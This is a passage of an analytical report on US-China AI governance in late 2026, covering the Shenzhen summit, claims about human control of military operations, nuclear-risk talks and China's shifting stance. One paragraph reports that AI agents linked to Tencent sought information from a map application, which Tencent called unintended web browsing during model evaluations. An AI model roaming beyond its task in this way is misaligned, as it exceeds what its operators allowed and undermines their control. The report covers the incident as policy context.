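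Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as AsiaOne reported. This would go well beyond the Lima statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in any written statement released after the meeting. The Chinese readout said that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, and Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that it named no limits on military systems. Both governments had published the same sentence after Lima, whereas the only evidence for the Shenzhen agreement on military operations was Bessent's description. He did not explain whether a commander would have to approve each strike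 or just the whole operation.

Talks on nuclear risk, the other topic the veterans considered feasible, advanced a little. Before the summit, unnamed sources told the South China Morning Post that China, Russia and the United States were discussing the role of AI in nuclear command and control, according to the Azerbaijani site Zerkalo. In Shenzhen the three countries' leaders declared that a nuclear war must never be fought and agreed to talk about reducing nuclear risks. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) describes the declaration but doesn't mention AI. The same article calls three-way nuclear negotiations neither fair nor realistic while China's arsenal is so much smaller, so the agreement to talk may not achieve much.

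It is unclear whether the round due in November took place, as there is no known account of it or list of participants. Taiwan's United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had set it for 27 November and were preparing it through the trade channel. On 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri was still proposing topics for it. His *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published by Caixin, suggested discussing what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent had presented Shenzhen as the place for the dialogue, so Washington could also count the summit as the promised exchange. A list of participants would be useful because the presence of TC260 and CAICT would show that Beijing had sent people able to discuss testing methods, which both bodies deal with.

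### How China's conduct differed from 2024

The clearest change was in the rank of the official leading the Chinese side. Yang Tao, a Foreign Ministry department head, led it in Geneva, and He Lifeng, a vice-premier, led it in New York. He Lifeng could make commitments that Yang presumably could not, and the two governments announced an incident channel within days of his meeting with Bessent, as one would expect if the Geneva delegation had lacked authority. But He Lifeng is a trade negotiator, and nothing suggests that he knew more than Yang about how a model might escape control.

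Beijing's public description of the talks changed too. In 2023 the Chinese readout of the Woodside meeting announced talks on AI without using the word "risk", but in September 2026 the Chinese text put risks first. That October, Wang Yi said that the two countries should keep AI under human control and "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). He was speaking to two visiting Americans, so the remarks may have been partly for show.

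China also had more reason to want an incident channel than in 2024, because it might have to explain an accident as well as demand an explanation for one. In October 2026, security researchers reported that AI agents linked to Tencent had been seeking information from a map application. Tencent said some agents had browsed the web in unintended ways while it evaluated other companies' models, but denied any deliberate targeting, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026).

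China's other positions hardly changed. In September the Foreign Ministry still called the United Nations the main channel for governing AI, as Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reported. When Washington and nine partners signed a declaration on AI supply chains days before Shenzhen, the ministry objected to closed and exclusive groupings, much as Xi's initiative had in 2023. Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing, voiced an old suspicion when he told Global Times that the United States seemed to want to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage, but by then this suspicion did not rule out talks.

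China went ahead with the Shenzhen meeting despite the new chip controls, as it had with the Woodside meeting. Neither government had given up anything of substance by late November, and the hawks could fairly say that China had conceded little. But an alert channel doesn't require concessions from either side, and its value depends on whether someone responds to the alerts.

The American side had also changed, which complicates the comparison with Geneva. Washington had moved the talks from its security staff to the Treasury, emphasised misuse by third parties and proposed a practical device instead of a general discussion of extreme risks. American laboratories had also supplied frightening examples that did not exist in May 2024. Chinese officials may have become more willing to discuss the danger, or may just have received an easier proposal.
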